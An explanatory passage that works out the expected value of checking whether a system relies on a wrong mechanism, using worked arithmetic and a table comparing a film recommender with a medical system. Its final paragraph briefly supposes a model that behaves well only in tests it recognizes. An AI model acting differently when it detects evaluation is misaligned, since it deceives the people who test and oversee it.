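Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a system relies on a wrong mechanism, meaning one that would fail if the inputs changed in a certain way. The chance of such a change while the system is in use is 0.05, and the failure would cost 1,000. If a perfect check would prevent the loss, the most it is worth paying for is:

0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 15

If the check costs 6, it is worth buying as long as the chance of the change is above 0.02.

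The figure of 15 applies when fixing the system is free and the check makes no mistakes. Suppose the check catches 80% of wrong mechanisms and falsely flags 10% of sound ones, and that rebuilding a flagged system costs the developer 20 and always succeeds. The check then prevents an average loss of 12. It flags the system 31% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), so rebuilding costs an average of 6.2. The check is worth 12 − 6.2, or 5.8.

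The next table compares two systems using invented figures, again with a perfect check and a free repair.

| | Film recommender | Medical system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong mechanism | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a change that exposes it | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| People affected | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss per person | $1 | $5,000 |
| Most the check is worth | $30,000 | $500,000 |

The recommender is 30 times as likely to fail, but the check is worth much less because each failure does so little harm. It still has some value, since small losses add up over many users. But if people stop watching the suggested films, the company can notice within days and retrain the recommender, so waiting for a failure may cost less than studying the mechanism. A hospital may not discover a missed diagnosis for months, and by then it may be too late to treat the patient.

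The chance of a change is often the hardest figure to estimate, and it may depend on the mechanism. For example, someone who learns that a classifier relies on a source tag can add the tag deliberately. The estimate should therefore be the chance of a damaging change if the mechanism is wrong, which may be much higher than the chance of an accidental change.

Ordinary use is the damaging change for a model that behaves well only in tests it recognizes. If the model in the first example were like this, the chance of the change would be close to 1 instead of 0.05, and a perfect check would be worth up to 300.
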